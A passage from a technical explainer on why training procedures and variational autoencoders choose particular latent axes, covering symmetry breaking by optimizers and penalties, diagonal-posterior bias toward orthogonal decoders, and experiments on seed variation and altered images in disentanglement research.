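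The repair also depends on the assumption that the readings are a linear mixture of independent factors. Nelson and colleagues point out that if the readings aren't such a mixture, there may be no independent linear components to find.

### When training scatters over equivalent solutions

PCA is consistent because it treats the rotated versions of its answer differently. Many training procedures don't. Let T be an operation that turns one solution into another that fits equally well, such as a rotation of the latent coordinates with a matching change to the decoder. Suppose that training treats every setting w of the weights and its counterpart Tw alike in three respects:

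- The objective has the same value at w and at Tw.
- The initialization is as likely to produce Tw as w.
- If one update takes w to w′, the same update takes Tw to Tw′.

If one run starts at w and another starts at Tw, then after every update the second run is at the counterpart of the first run's position. The two starting points are equally likely, so the two end points are too. Over many seeds, the runs split evenly between the two solutions.

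*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) uses the same step-by-step argument to study whether rotating all of a network's inputs changes its predictions. In the simplest case, two people fit a linear regression by gradient descent, one on the original data and the other on the same data in rotated coordinates. If the second person's starting weights are rotated in the same way, the two make identical predictions at every step.

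The lamp example shows how widely the solutions can vary between training runs. The model is x = Wz plus a little fixed sensor noise, with standard Gaussian latents and a 2 × 2 matrix W of trainable weights. Its likelihood depends on W only through WWᵀ, which stays the same when W becomes WQ for any rotation Q. If the starting weights are independent standard Gaussians, W and WQ are equally likely starting points. Gradient descent from these two points gives solutions that also differ by Q, so every angle of the trained decoder is equally likely.

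If order and sign don't matter, the axes repeat every 90 degrees. The chance that a run ends within 10 degrees of brightness and displacement is 20/90, or about 22%, and so is the chance that two runs end within 10 degrees of each other. Yet once they have converged, all of these runs agree perfectly up to rigid transformations.

Fixing the seed would also make the runs agree up to signed permutations, but a different seed would produce a different angle. Training will choose the same axes across seeds only if something breaks the symmetry.

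### Where the symmetry can break

The objective, the architecture, the initialization or the optimizer can break the symmetry. Li and colleagues list which common choices preserve which symmetries in a fully connected network, where every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They consider rotations of the inputs, but the same algebra applies to the lamp's latents, because in both cases the rotation multiplies a weight matrix from one side.

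| Part of training | Treats all rotations alike | Treats only reorderings and sign flips alike |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the objective | Sum of squared weights (L2) | Sum of absolute weights (L1) |
| Initialization | Independent Gaussian weights | Independent weights from most other symmetric distributions |
| Optimizer | Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Adam, AdaGrad |

A training objective can break the symmetry and still choose a bad solution, as a slight L1 penalty would for the lamp's decoder. The absolute values of the decoder's coefficients sum to 6 when the latents are brightness and displacement, and to about 5.66 when they are the 45-degree mixtures. The minimum over all rotations is about 5.37, at a rotation of roughly 27 degrees in either direction. At that minimum, one latent is a rescaled reading from a single sensor, which is the first sensor in one solution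 and the second in the other. The penalty would therefore choose latents that are wrong in both rooms. Runs would also split between the two solutions, because the data are symmetric in the two sensors.

The lower bound that VAEs maximize can also break the symmetry.

The architecture of a convolutional network treats neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones, because it slides the same small filter across an image. A rotation that mixes all the pixels together destroys this arrangement. A decoder can restrict latent variables in a similar way, for instance by letting each latent affect only a fixed block of pixels.

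*Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) describes a deliberate change of this kind to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer's attention heads compare "query" and "key" vectors through their inner product, which doesn't change when both vectors rotate together. Adding fixed random biases to the queries breaks this symmetry. A single bias direction is not enough, because rotations around it remain possible. Removing every rotation in d dimensions takes at least d independent directions. But random directions have no connection to the factors behind the data, so they give no reason to expect training to choose the right solution.

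If the initial weights are independent Gaussians, their density depends only on their distance from the origin, so every direction is equally likely. Independent uniform weights instead fill a cube, which extends farther toward its corners than toward its faces. This makes some rotations of the initial weights less likely than others, though training may later remove the difference.

Adam, one of the most widely used optimizers, gives each weight its own step size, based on that weight's past gradients. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, so the weights change in the proportion (1, 1). Rotating the problem by 45 degrees turns the gradient into (1.41, 2.83), but Adam still changes the weights in the proportion (1, 1). Rotating the original step would have given (0, 1.41). Gradient descent's step does rotate with the problem,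 because it is a fixed multiple of the gradient.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) studies this for models that depend on two weight matrices U and V only through their product UVᵀ. Replacing U and V with UQ and VQ, for any rotation Q, leaves the product unchanged. Singh proves that gradient descent and several other optimizers, including Muon and Shampoo, respect this symmetry, while Adam, RMSProp and Lion do not. The choice of axes also affects training in practice. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) found that Adam trained transformers less well after random rotations of the parameter space.

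Symmetry under rotations of the data is easy to confuse with symmetry among latent solutions. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls a learner rotationally invariant if its predictions stay the same when all its training and test inputs are rotated. These learners include any algorithm that first runs PCA or ICA on the data. When the data rotate, the principal directions rotate with them, so the components do not change, but PCA still picks definite axes for the latents. Knowing that a learner is rotationally invariant therefore doesn't tell us whether training will choose the same latent solution every time.

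### Whether the break suits the data

Ng's results also show how much a well-chosen break can help. He compared L1 and L2 penalties in logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no label, using 100 training examples and up to 1,000 input features. In a test where only one feature was relevant, the error stayed low with L1 even at 1,000 features, but with L2, which is rotationally invariant, it rose quickly towards 50%, the error rate of random guessing. Ng proved that the number of examples needed with L1 grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features, whereas for any rotationally invariant learner it grows at least linearly in the worst case.

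Li and colleagues found an even larger gap. Their task is to decide whether the first half of an input's d coordinates has a larger sum of squares than the second half. The number of examples a suitable convolutional network needs does not grow with d. A fully connected network needs at least on the order of d² examples if its training treats all rotations alike, as ordinary gradient descent from Gaussian weights does. It needs this many because a learner that does equally well on every rotated version of a task must be able to learn all of those versions, and there are a great many.

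These advantages arise because the learner suits the task. The L1 penalty helped because the relevant quantity was one of the features Ng supplied. If the label had depended equally on all 1,000 features, preferring to use only a few would have hurt performance. New labelled examples would reveal that mismatch, but further readings can't reveal that training chose the wrong one of several likelihood-equivalent latents.

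The likelihood may have infinitely many maximizers, but a training procedure that breaks the symmetry can still return the same one every time. This answers the theorem as a claim about likelihood, but the theorem still applies to procedures, because a procedure favours the same axes in the second room as in the first. Its choice is correct only if the real factors happen to lie along those axes, which is an assumption about the data.

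Nelson and colleagues prove consistency from assumptions about the model. To prove correctness, they also assume that the true factors are independent and non-Gaussian and that the process turning them into observations roughly preserves distances. Such assumptions can be reasonable. Someone who knows that there is one lamp, midway between two identical sensors, can expect brightness to move the readings together and displacement to move them in opposite directions. If brightness also has the larger effect, PCA will separate the two. But they would have to look at the room to learn about the lamp, because the readings alone wouldn't tell them.

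## How does a variational autoencoder choose its axes?

Trained VAEs often have coordinates that each follow one recognizable factor, such as the direction in which a face is turned. This happens because VAEs maximize a lower bound on the likelihood. With a standard Gaussian prior, training on the likelihood itself would leave the orientation of the axes to chance, as it does for the lamp's linear model.

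Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the effect to the encoder's diagonal posterior. For each observation, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² for every latent coordinate and treats the coordinates' uncertainties as independent, so the covariance matrix of q(z|x) is diagonal. If the encoder's whole distribution could rotate with the latent space, rotation would leave the lower bound unchanged, as it does the likelihood. But rotating a diagonal posterior usually makes the uncertainties correlated, which the encoder cannot represent. Rolínek and colleagues assume that people adopted the diagonal form because it is easy to compute, hence "by accident" in the title.

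### The loss of a β-VAE

Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE in 2017 by giving the KL divergence in the lower bound an adjustable weight β. With β = 1 it is an ordinary VAE. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, write the loss that training minimizes in a form that, for one observation x, comes to

L(x) = E‖Dec(z) − x‖² + (β/2) Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1).

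The first term is the reconstruction error, averaged over the random noise that the encoder adds. The decoder receives z = μ + ε, where εⱼ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σⱼ².

The second term is β times the KL divergence between q(z|x) and the prior. A coordinate contributes nothing to it if μⱼ = 0 and σⱼ² = 1, but then it carries no information about x. The μⱼ² part keeps the means near zero. The −log σⱼ² part penalizes small variances, so each tenfold cut in a variance raises the KL divergence by about 1.15. Without this part, training could shrink the noise to nothing, and the VAE would become a plain autoencoder, which has no preferred axes.

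In practice, a VAE's coordinates divide into two groups. The decoder doesn't use some of them, and their variance stays near 1. The others have variances so far below 1 that σⱼ² is negligible next to −log σⱼ². Rolínek and colleagues checked how soon training reaches this state by dropping the negligible parts from the KL divergence. On all five of their datasets, the simplified version stayed within 3% of the true value for at least the last 90% of training.

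### What the noise costs

Let the decoder be a matrix D with columns c₁, …, c_d, so that cⱼ is the change in the output when zⱼ rises by one unit. The decoder turns μ + ε into Dμ + ε₁c₁ + … + ε_d c_d. When this is compared with x, the expected squared error is

‖Dμ − x‖² + Σⱼ σⱼ²‖cⱼ‖².

The second part is the error that the noise adds. It has no terms that combine two different columns, because a diagonal posterior makes the εⱼ independent with mean zero.

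If we rotate the latent space, and the means and the decoder rotate with it, the first part of the error and the sum of the μⱼ² stay the same. For the KL divergence to stay the same too, the sum of the log σⱼ² must not change, which fixes the product of the variances. The remaining question is how small the error from noise can be for a given product.

For a given decoder, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives the answer:

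Σⱼ σⱼ²‖cⱼ‖² ≥ d (Πⱼ σⱼ²)^(1/d) (Πⱼ ‖cⱼ‖²)^(1/d).

The two sides are equal when every coordinate contributes the same amount, so a coordinate with a strong effect on the output should get little noise.

Rotating the latent space changes the right-hand side only through the product of the column lengths. By Hadamard's inequality, this product is at least the volume of the parallelepiped that the columns span, and equals it only if the columns are orthogonal. Rotation doesn't change this volume, so the loss from noise is lowest when the decoder's columns are orthogonal.

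For example, let the decoder be diag(2, 1) multiplied by a rotation, and let the product of the two variances be 0.0001.

| Rotation | Squared column lengths | Least noise cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4 and 1 | 0.0400 |
| 10° | 3.91 and 1.09 | 0.0413 |
| 30° | 3.25 and 1.75 | 0.0477 |
| 45° | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.0500 |

At 0 degrees the best variances are 0.005 and 0.02, so the more influential coordinate gets a quarter as much noise as the other. At 45 degrees both coordinates are equally influential, the best variances are 0.01 and 0.01, and the reconstruction error from the noise is 25% higher. In an example from Rolínek and colleagues, the decoder is more uneven, with squared column lengths of 50 and 3, and a 45-degree rotation more than doubles this error.

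The extra penalty disappears if the encoder can use a full covariance matrix. At 45 degrees, it could give both coordinates a variance of 0.0125 and a covariance of 0.0075 with the appropriate sign. This is the best noise from the unrotated case, rotated by 45 degrees. Its covariance matrix has the same determinant, 0.0001, and the penalty is again 0.04.

### Factors with equal influence

If the decoder is a multiple of a rotation, its columns are orthogonal and equally long at every angle. The noise then adds the same amount to the loss at every angle, so the loss doesn't favor any set of axes. Any decoder matrix can be written as a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation. The stretch factors are its singular values, and the mechanism works only if they differ.

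Rolínek and colleagues tested this with points from a square whose two side directions were the true factors. When the sides were equal, retraining the same linear β-VAE gave arbitrarily rotated axes. They then lengthened one side and scored the results for disentanglement from 0 to 1, comparing how well the best and second-best latent coordinates predict each factor. The last column of the table, calculated from the formula above, shows how much more the noise adds to the loss at 45 degrees than at 0.

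| Ratio of the sides | Disentanglement score (mean ± standard deviation) | Extra noise cost at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.51 ± 0.28 | 0% |
| 1.2 | 0.76 ± 0.25 | 1.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.98 ± 0.06 | 8.3% |

Rolínek and colleagues conclude that even a slight rescaling restores the alignment. The change seems more gradual in their results, where runs at a ratio of 1.2 still varied almost as much as those at 1.0. In theory any difference between the singular values determines the axes, but when the difference is small, turning the axes improves the training objective only slightly.

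### Principal components in both rooms

The argument so far determines the angles between the decoder's columns, but not their directions. Zietlow and colleagues resolve this for VAEs with a linear encoder and decoder. They hold every reconstruction fixed, give each latent coordinate unit variance across the dataset, and keep the simplified KL divergence constant. They prove that, under these conditions, latent noise adds the least reconstruction error when the latent axes are the principal components of the data, apart from order and sign.

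The theorem covers only this simplified problem, in which only the loss due to noise varies. It also requires the noise variances to be distinct. Zietlow and colleagues say it does not apply directly to nonlinear decoders, though they think it is a useful guide to them.

There is also an argument for the linear case that avoids the simplified problem. Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, presents it, building on a 2019 result by Lucas and colleagues. Let the model be x = Wz plus Gaussian noise with variance s². Its true posterior p(z|x), the distribution of the latents given an observation, has the covariance matrix

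(I + WᵀW/s²)⁻¹.

The true posterior's covariance matrix is diagonal only if the columns of W are orthogonal, so an encoder with diagonal covariance can reproduce the posterior only in that case. The lower bound equals the log-likelihood when the encoder reproduces the true posterior, and is smaller otherwise. So among the infinitely many matrices W that maximize the likelihood, only those with orthogonal columns also maximize the bound. If the singular values of W differ, these are all the same solution with its axes reordered or flipped, which gives eight versions when there are two latents.

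For the lamp and its two sensors, WᵀW is diag(8, 2) when the latents are brightness and displacement. When the latents are the 45-degree mixtures, its diagonal entries are both 5 and its off-diagonal entries are both 3. A linear VAE with a diagonal posterior would therefore learn brightness and displacement as its latents. Like PCA, it would learn the same latents in the room with two lamps, where they are wrong.

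Allen describes the same result more favourably, as a proof that a linear VAE with distinct singular values identifies the "ground-truth independent components". The description differs because Allen defines those components, in the linear case, as the independent Gaussian variables along the principal directions of the data. Allen argues that any earlier rotation of the latents is immaterial because it leaves p(x) unchanged. By that definition, the VAE finds the right components in both rooms. But someone who wants the brightness of each lamp needs to know that rotation, which the definition ignores.

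### A gap that depends on the angle

The bound falls short of the log-likelihood by the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior:

bound = log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)).

Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, use this identity to explain when a restricted encoder removes an ambiguity. Suppose we transform the latents in a way that preserves the prior, and change the decoder to keep p(x) the same. This also transforms the true posterior. If the encoder can match the old posterior but not the new one, the best achievable bound is lower for the new model, even though the likelihood is equal.

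With a Gaussian prior and a diagonal posterior, a rotation avoids this penalty only if the posterior is Gaussian and the rotation mixes only coordinates with equal variances. Kumar and Poole also prove a version of this result for β-VAEs whose encoder cannot match the true posterior even in the best model. They conclude that the construction behind Locatello and colleagues' 2019 theorem should change the value of the bound in most VAEs used for disentanglement.

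For the lamp, if the sensor noise is small, the bound is lower for the 45-degree mixtures than for brightness and displacement by ln(5/4), or about 0.22, per reading. After 1,000 readings the difference is about 223. The likelihood ratio between the two models is still exactly 1, whereas a log-likelihood difference of that size would mean odds of about 10⁹⁷ to 1 in favour of brightness and displacement. The difference in the bound comes entirely from the encoder's restriction, and it is just as large in the room with two lamps.

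This selection doesn't depend on the path training takes. It follows from comparing the best values the bound can reach, so it applies to any optimizer that reaches the optimum, whether or not the optimizer treats all rotations alike.

Kumar and Poole tested the prediction with 4,000 points in two dimensions. To generate the data, they multiplied two Gaussian latents by a matrix with columns of length 2 and 1, applied a nonlinear function such as tanh in some versions, and added a little noise. They trained VAEs for different lengths of time and measured the angle between the true and the inferred latents. With a diagonal covariance, the runs converged on one angle as the bound increased. Kumar and Poole report that further biases in the optimizer do not explain this. The agreement between runs does not show that they found the true latents, because the columns of the matrix were not made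 orthogonal and the runs could therefore agree on an angle other than zero.

Restricting a VAE to a diagonal posterior can slow training. In Allen's experiments with linear VAEs, models with diagonal and full posteriors both fitted the data, but only the diagonal models' axes turned towards the principal components. The diagonal models also learned their parameters more slowly. Allen explains that they had to find one of a finite set of solutions, whereas models with full posteriors could settle on any of infinitely many.

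### Nonlinear decoders

A nonlinear decoder is approximately linear in a small enough region around any point z. Its Jacobian J(z) is the matrix of its partial derivatives at z, and column j is the rate at which the output changes with zⱼ. If the encoder's noise is small, the noise penalty near each data point has the same form as for a linear decoder, with the columns of the Jacobian in place of the fixed columns cⱼ.

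The main theorem of Rolínek and colleagues states that the columns of the decoder's Jacobian are orthogonal at every data point when the noise distribution and the rotation of the latent space are optimal, and that every local minimum of this optimization problem is global. However, the proof allows a different rotation at each data point, and a single decoder may not be able to achieve the best rotation at every point at once. The theorem also concerns minimizing the sum of the logarithms of the losses caused by the noise, rather than the sum of the losses themselves. Rolínek and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the argument indirect, though they prove a version without the logarithm for a single data point.

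Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, derived a formula for what the bound rewards. They studied decoders with very little observation noise and encoders flexible enough to reach the best solution for every x. As the noise shrinks, the encoder's mean approaches the exact inverse of the decoder, and the bound approaches

log p(x) − [Σₖ log‖Jₖ‖ − log|det J|],

where Jₖ is the k-th column of the Jacobian. By Hadamard's inequality the bracket is never negative, and it is zero only when the columns are orthogonal. For the lamp's 45-degree mixtures it equals ln 5 − ln 4, which is the gap calculated above. The derivation assumes as many latents as observed variables, whereas images have far more pixels than a VAE has latents. Allen also lists some discrepancies in the paper, though its formula agrees with the exact calculation for the lamp.

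The bracketed term had already appeared in independent mechanism analysis, which Gresele and colleagues proposed in 2021 for nonlinear ICA. This analysis assumes that each latent variable influences the observations without being tuned to the influence of the others. Mathematically, the columns of the true Jacobian must be orthogonal. If the process that generated the data meets this condition, a VAE's bias toward orthogonal columns matches a real property of that process. Reizinger and colleagues report that VAEs recovered the true factors of synthetic and image data that met the condition.

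Orthogonality alone doesn't guarantee a unique answer, as the decoder with equal singular values shows. Reizinger and colleagues explain that the condition excludes the classical counterexamples to nonlinear ICA, including the Darmois construction. They report that other researchers have proved local identifiability, but they had no proof of full identifiability themselves. Allen cites later analysis as showing that the class of decoders with orthogonal columns is not identifiable as a whole.

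### What else disentanglement requires

Allen's contribution is to say what has to hold besides orthogonality. The paper defines disentanglement by the distribution of the decoder's outputs. This distribution must split into independent one-dimensional factors, each of which follows a single latent coordinate. Allen proves that this happens if and only if the decoder meets two conditions almost everywhere:

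- the columns of its Jacobian are orthogonal;
- the length of column i depends only on zᵢ.

Polar coordinates meet the first condition but not the second. Moving outwards and moving around the circle are always at right angles, but a one-degree turn covers more distance far from the centre than close to it. Similarly, in pictures of simple shapes, turning a large shape changes more pixels than turning a small one. Size and orientation would therefore fail this test of disentanglement, although most people would call them separate factors.

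The connection to VAEs is an equation for the best Gaussian posterior, which earlier work had only in approximate form. Let Σ be the posterior's covariance matrix and s² the decoder's noise variance. Then

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βs²) E[JᵀJ − (x − Dec(z))ᵀH],

where the average is over z drawn from q(z|x), and H contains the decoder's second derivatives. A diagonal Σ can satisfy this equation only if the average on the right is diagonal as well, so training favours decoders for which it is.

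This falls short of the two conditions. The matrix has to be diagonal only on average, and only where the encoder places its probability. Off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ could also cancel those of the second term. If each term is diagonal on its own, the first condition follows exactly and the second approximately. Allen suggests that these qualifications may be why disentanglement in VAEs is unreliable.

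The equation also suggests why a larger β often improves disentanglement. In a VAE with a Gaussian decoder, multiplying the KL divergence by β has the same effect as assuming β times as much noise variance in the observations. The posteriors become wider and overlap more, so the pressure towards diagonal derivatives covers more of the latent space. A larger β also makes reconstructions blurrier.

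Allen also proves an identifiability theorem for nonlinear VAEs, but it assumes that the decoder and the process that generated the data both satisfy the two conditions. The data alone may not be enough to check whether the process does.

### Diagonal and full posteriors compared

If the diagonal posterior is responsible, giving the posterior a full covariance matrix should remove the effect. Rolínek and colleagues made this comparison in 2019 on three datasets. The first was a rectangle, twice as long as wide, placed at an angle in three dimensions. The second was a square that a random neural network had bent into six dimensions. The third was dSprites, a standard collection of images of simple shapes that vary in position, size and orientation.

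They scored disentanglement as before and measured how far each decoder was from having orthogonal columns. A distance of zero means perfect orthogonality. Untrained random decoders had distances of 0.79 on the rectangle, 0.89 on the bent square and 1.86 on dSprites.

| Dataset and measure | Diagonal β-VAE | Full-covariance β-VAE | Plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, disentanglement | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
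| Rectangle, distance from orthogonality | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Bent square, disentanglement | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Bent square, distance from orthogonality | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| dSprites, disentanglement | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| dSprites, distance from orthogonality | 0.76 | 1.73 | 1.62 |

The diagonal posterior led to more orthogonal decoders on all three datasets, and the full-covariance version resembled the plain autoencoder, as the theory predicts. Among repeated runs of the same β-VAE on dSprites, more orthogonal decoders tended to have higher disentanglement scores.

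The rectangle is the most favourable case, because its sides are both the true factors and the principal directions. On the dSprites images, a harder test, the diagonal β-VAE beat the alternatives but scored only 0.33 out of 1. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the effect on orthogonality was modest. The distance from orthogonality was 1.59 for an ordinary VAE, 1.93 with a full covariance matrix and 2.11 for random decoders.

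Allen repeated the comparison on dSprites with ten latents and a range of β values, averaging over five runs. With diagonal posteriors, disentanglement and the diagonality of the decoder's derivatives both broadly increased with β. With full posteriors, there was no clear trend. The JᵀJ term became more clearly diagonal than the second-derivative term, so the evidence is stronger for orthogonal columns than for the second condition.

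Evidence also comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which also turn random latents into images but have no encoder and so no posterior. According to Allen, GANs don't usually disentangle by default, but they do when researchers penalize their derivatives for not being diagonal. This supports the link between the decoder's derivatives and disentanglement, while the comparisons of posteriors support the link between the diagonal posterior and those derivatives.

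These directions match the factors because of properties of the datasets, and Zietlow and colleagues showed that small changes to the images can spoil the match.

### A second bias in newer VAEs

Many later VAEs add a penalty that discourages dependence between latent coordinates. The best-known example, β-TCVAE, penalizes the total correlation, which is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the latents across the whole dataset and the product of their individual distributions. If that joint distribution is a standard Gaussian, the total correlation is zero however the latent space is rotated, so the penalty can't determine the axes, which still depend on the diagonal posterior.

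Chen, Xiang and Wang (2025) argue in *Disentangling Granularity* that the penalty introduces a bias towards factors simple enough to fit in a single coordinate. Their alternative sorts the latents into groups and penalizes only the dependence between groups. Twelve latents, for example, can be split into groups of one, two, three, four or six. With groups of one, the method reduces to β-TCVAE.

Chen and colleagues trained more than 100,000 models on five datasets, with networks of different sizes. As the networks grew, the group size that gave the best lower bound first fell and then rose. With a suitable group size, the new model achieved a better bound than β-TCVAE, except in some cases on dSprites. They interpret the better bound as a sign that complex factors need several coordinates each, but it doesn't show that a group corresponds to a real factor. The new penalty also ignores dependence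 within a group, so it doesn't favor any particular axes there.

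## How reliable is the VAE's choice across seeds and datasets?

In theory, a diagonal posterior gives a VAE preferred axes. But a nonlinear network may not find them in every run, and the true factors may lie along other axes. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly on synthetic images generated from known factors.

### Fifty seeds for every setting

The largest test of consistency comes from the same work as the 2019 theorem. Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of VAE, including β-VAE and β-TCVAE, that differ only in how the objective regularizes the latents. They trained each kind on eight datasets at six regularization strengths, with 50 seeds per setting, for a total of 14,400 models. The 2019 version covered seven datasets and about 12,000 models. The eighth dataset, MPI3D, was added later and contains photographs of a real robotic arm. All the models used the same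 convolutional architecture, ten latent coordinates, a diagonal posterior and the Adam optimizer.

The researchers then compared each representation with the true factors, using seven scores. For one of these, the mutual information gap (MIG), they measured how many bits of information each latent coordinate carries about a factor. They subtracted the second-highest value from the highest, divided by the factor's entropy (its total uncertainty in bits), and averaged over the factors. For example, a factor with eight equally likely values has an entropy of 3 bits. If one coordinate reveals the value exactly and the others reveal nothing, the factor scores (3 − 0)/3 = 1. If the best coordinate carries 2 bits and the next best 1.5, it scores 0.17. The MIG doesn't penalize a coordinate for carrying information about two factors.

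On average across datasets and scores, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the results. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and Locatello and colleagues attribute the remaining 41% to the seed. Differences between seeds were often large enough for a run at a poor setting to beat a run at a good one. The table gives the figures for the MIG, with the last column calculated as the remainder.

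| Dataset | Explained by method | Explained by method and strength | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 72% | 89% | 11% |
| Color-dSprites | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| dSprites | 27% | 71% | 29% |
| Scream-dSprites | 45% | 66% | 34% |
| Cars3D | 34% | 60% | 40% |
| Shapes3D | 21% | 57% | 43% |
| MPI3D | 45% | 56% | 44% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 10% | 29% | 71% |

These scores measure correctness, but they also provide evidence about consistency. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs leaves the MIG unchanged, so two runs with clearly different MIGs must differ in more than the order and signs of their coordinates. Two runs with the same MIG may still disagree, because they can mix the factors to the same degree in different ways.

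The percentages depend on which regularization strengths the researchers tried, and they don't measure how large the variation was. Zietlow and colleagues reported the variation with the strength fixed. Their β-VAE had an average MIG of 0.60 on Shapes3D over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.31. On dSprites, the average was 0.23 and the standard deviation was 0.08.

Part of this variation may come from the scores. Locatello and colleagues show two Shapes3D models that look about equally disentangled but have MIGs of 0.66 and 0.33. Another common score, DCI disentanglement, measures whether each coordinate helps predict only one factor. It ranks the same two models in the opposite order, at 0.77 and 0.94.

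### Recognizing a good run

Variation between seeds would matter less if people could recognize the good runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues compared the disentanglement scores with several quantities that can be computed without labels, including the reconstruction error, the KL divergence and the lower bound. They found some correlations but no clear pattern.

They also tried to reuse good settings. Settings that had scored best on the same dataset and measure, but with another seed, did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 81.9% of trials. This fell to 59.6% when the settings came from a different dataset, and to 52.7% when the measure also differed. Even someone with the right settings wouldn't know which of the 50 seeds to keep. Duan and colleagues responded in 2019 with a method that selects models by their stability, which helps only if the solution the runs share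 is also the disentangled one.

*Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) trained every model with ten seeds and found markedly different encodings. For each family of models, it reports only the seed with the lowest reconstruction error, which it acknowledges is a best-case protocol.

Other recent tests of seeds have had mixed results. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), the DCI score of a β-VAE on dSprites ranged from 0.157 to 0.471 depending on the seed, while FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and the standard VAE varied little. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports DCI scores on Shapes3D (mean ± standard deviation) of 0.613 ± 0.114 for β-TCVAE, 0.723 ± 0.013 for the newer DisDiff-VQ, and 0.837 ± 0.105 for the paper's own method. Newer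 methods can score higher on this dataset, but they aren't always more consistent.

*Exploring coupled tropical Pacific variability within a Multi-branch β-Variational Autoencoder* (2026) trained 50 copies of a β-VAE on climate records and matched each copy's coordinates as closely as possible to those of a reference run. The average correlation between matched coordinates was only about 0.5 in absolute value. At a correlation of 0.5, one coordinate explains a quarter of the other's variance. The model used a very small β (0.0005), which may have weakened the pressure towards particular axes.

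### Images altered to favour another solution

Zietlow and colleagues tested correctness more directly. They suspected that VAEs succeed on the standard datasets because their factors happen to lie along the directions of greatest variance, at least among images that are close to one another. If so, a small change to the images should make a VAE fail, even if the factors stay the same.

A linear example shows why a small change might be enough. Let two independent factors with variance 1 produce the readings x₁ = 1.1s₁ and x₂ = s₂, so that the principal components are the factors themselves. Now change the readings to

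x₁ = 1.1s₁ + 0.2s₂ and x₂ = 0.2s₁ + s₂.

The variance of each reading rises by only 0.04, but the principal components turn by 38 degrees. s₁ now contributes 62% of the first component's variance and s₂ contributes 38%. The ratio of the singular values rises from 1.1 to about 1.5, which pushes a linear VAE more strongly toward particular axes. Its runs would therefore learn more similar axes than before, but they would be the wrong axes.

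For images, Zietlow and colleagues took the wrong axes from the VAE's own training runs. They reasoned that if different seeds give different results, the training objective must have several competing minima, some disentangled and some entangled. They therefore trained a β-VAE repeatedly and kept the runs with the highest and lowest MIG. Both models could reconstruct the original images, but they distributed the latent noise differently.

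The researchers then trained another network that takes an image's generative factors and produces a faint pattern to add to the image. They froze the encoders of the two selected VAEs and kept feeding them the original images, so the latent codes stayed the same. The decoders learned to reconstruct the altered images from those codes, while the pattern network learned to make reconstruction easier for the entangled VAE and harder for the disentangled one. The pattern could change a pixel by at most 0.175 on Shapes3D and 0.1 on dSprites, on a scale from 0 to 1.

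Finally, they trained new models on the original images, on the altered images, and on images with random noise of the same maximum size. The table shows the MIG on Shapes3D (mean ± standard deviation over ten seeds).

| Method | Original | Altered | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 ± 0.31 | 0.09 ± 0.14 | 0.66 ± 0.05 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 ± 0.20 | 0.24 ± 0.16 | 0.60 ± 0.11 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 ± 0.18 | 0.07 ± 0.05 | 0.33 ± 0.20 |
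| SlowVAE | 0.53 ± 0.19 | 0.13 ± 0.08 | 0.60 ± 0.10 |
| Permutation-contrastive learning (PCL) | 0.44 ± 0.06 | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 0.40 ± 0.07 |

All four VAEs lost more than half of their score on the altered images. The β-VAE's score fell close to the 0.06 that a plain autoencoder scored on the original images. Random noise did not lower the scores, so the drop must come from the pattern of the changes rather than their size. Stronger regularization recovered part of the lost score, but only once the models left too many coordinates unused to represent every factor.

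The evidence is weaker on dSprites. The designed changes lowered the β-VAE's score from 0.23 to 0.07, but random noise alone lowered it to 0.14. FactorVAE scored slightly lower with noise (0.16) than with the designed changes (0.20). Zietlow and colleagues explain that dSprites images differ so little that noise can hide the weaker factors, such as orientation.

The PCL result shows that the altered images still contain enough information to recover the factors as well as before. But PCL is not a VAE, and it has the advantage of learning from the order of successive images. SlowVAE also uses sequences, and its designers proved its model is identifiable if the factors change sparsely over time. Its score still fell to 0.13, which suggests training relied more on the local structure of the images than on the assumption behind the proof.

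This experiment shows which solution VAEs tend to learn, and that a faint change to the images can make that solution differ from the correct one. It does not demonstrate Theorem 1, which leaves the distribution of the observations alone and describes the same data with different factors. Zietlow and colleagues kept the factors and changed the observations. The altered images have a different distribution from the originals, so the theorem does not require a method to fail on them.

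### Squares that are all equally far apart

The altered images came from optimizing against a trained VAE. In *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, Michlo, Klein and James (2022) instead used a simple rule to build a difficult dataset.

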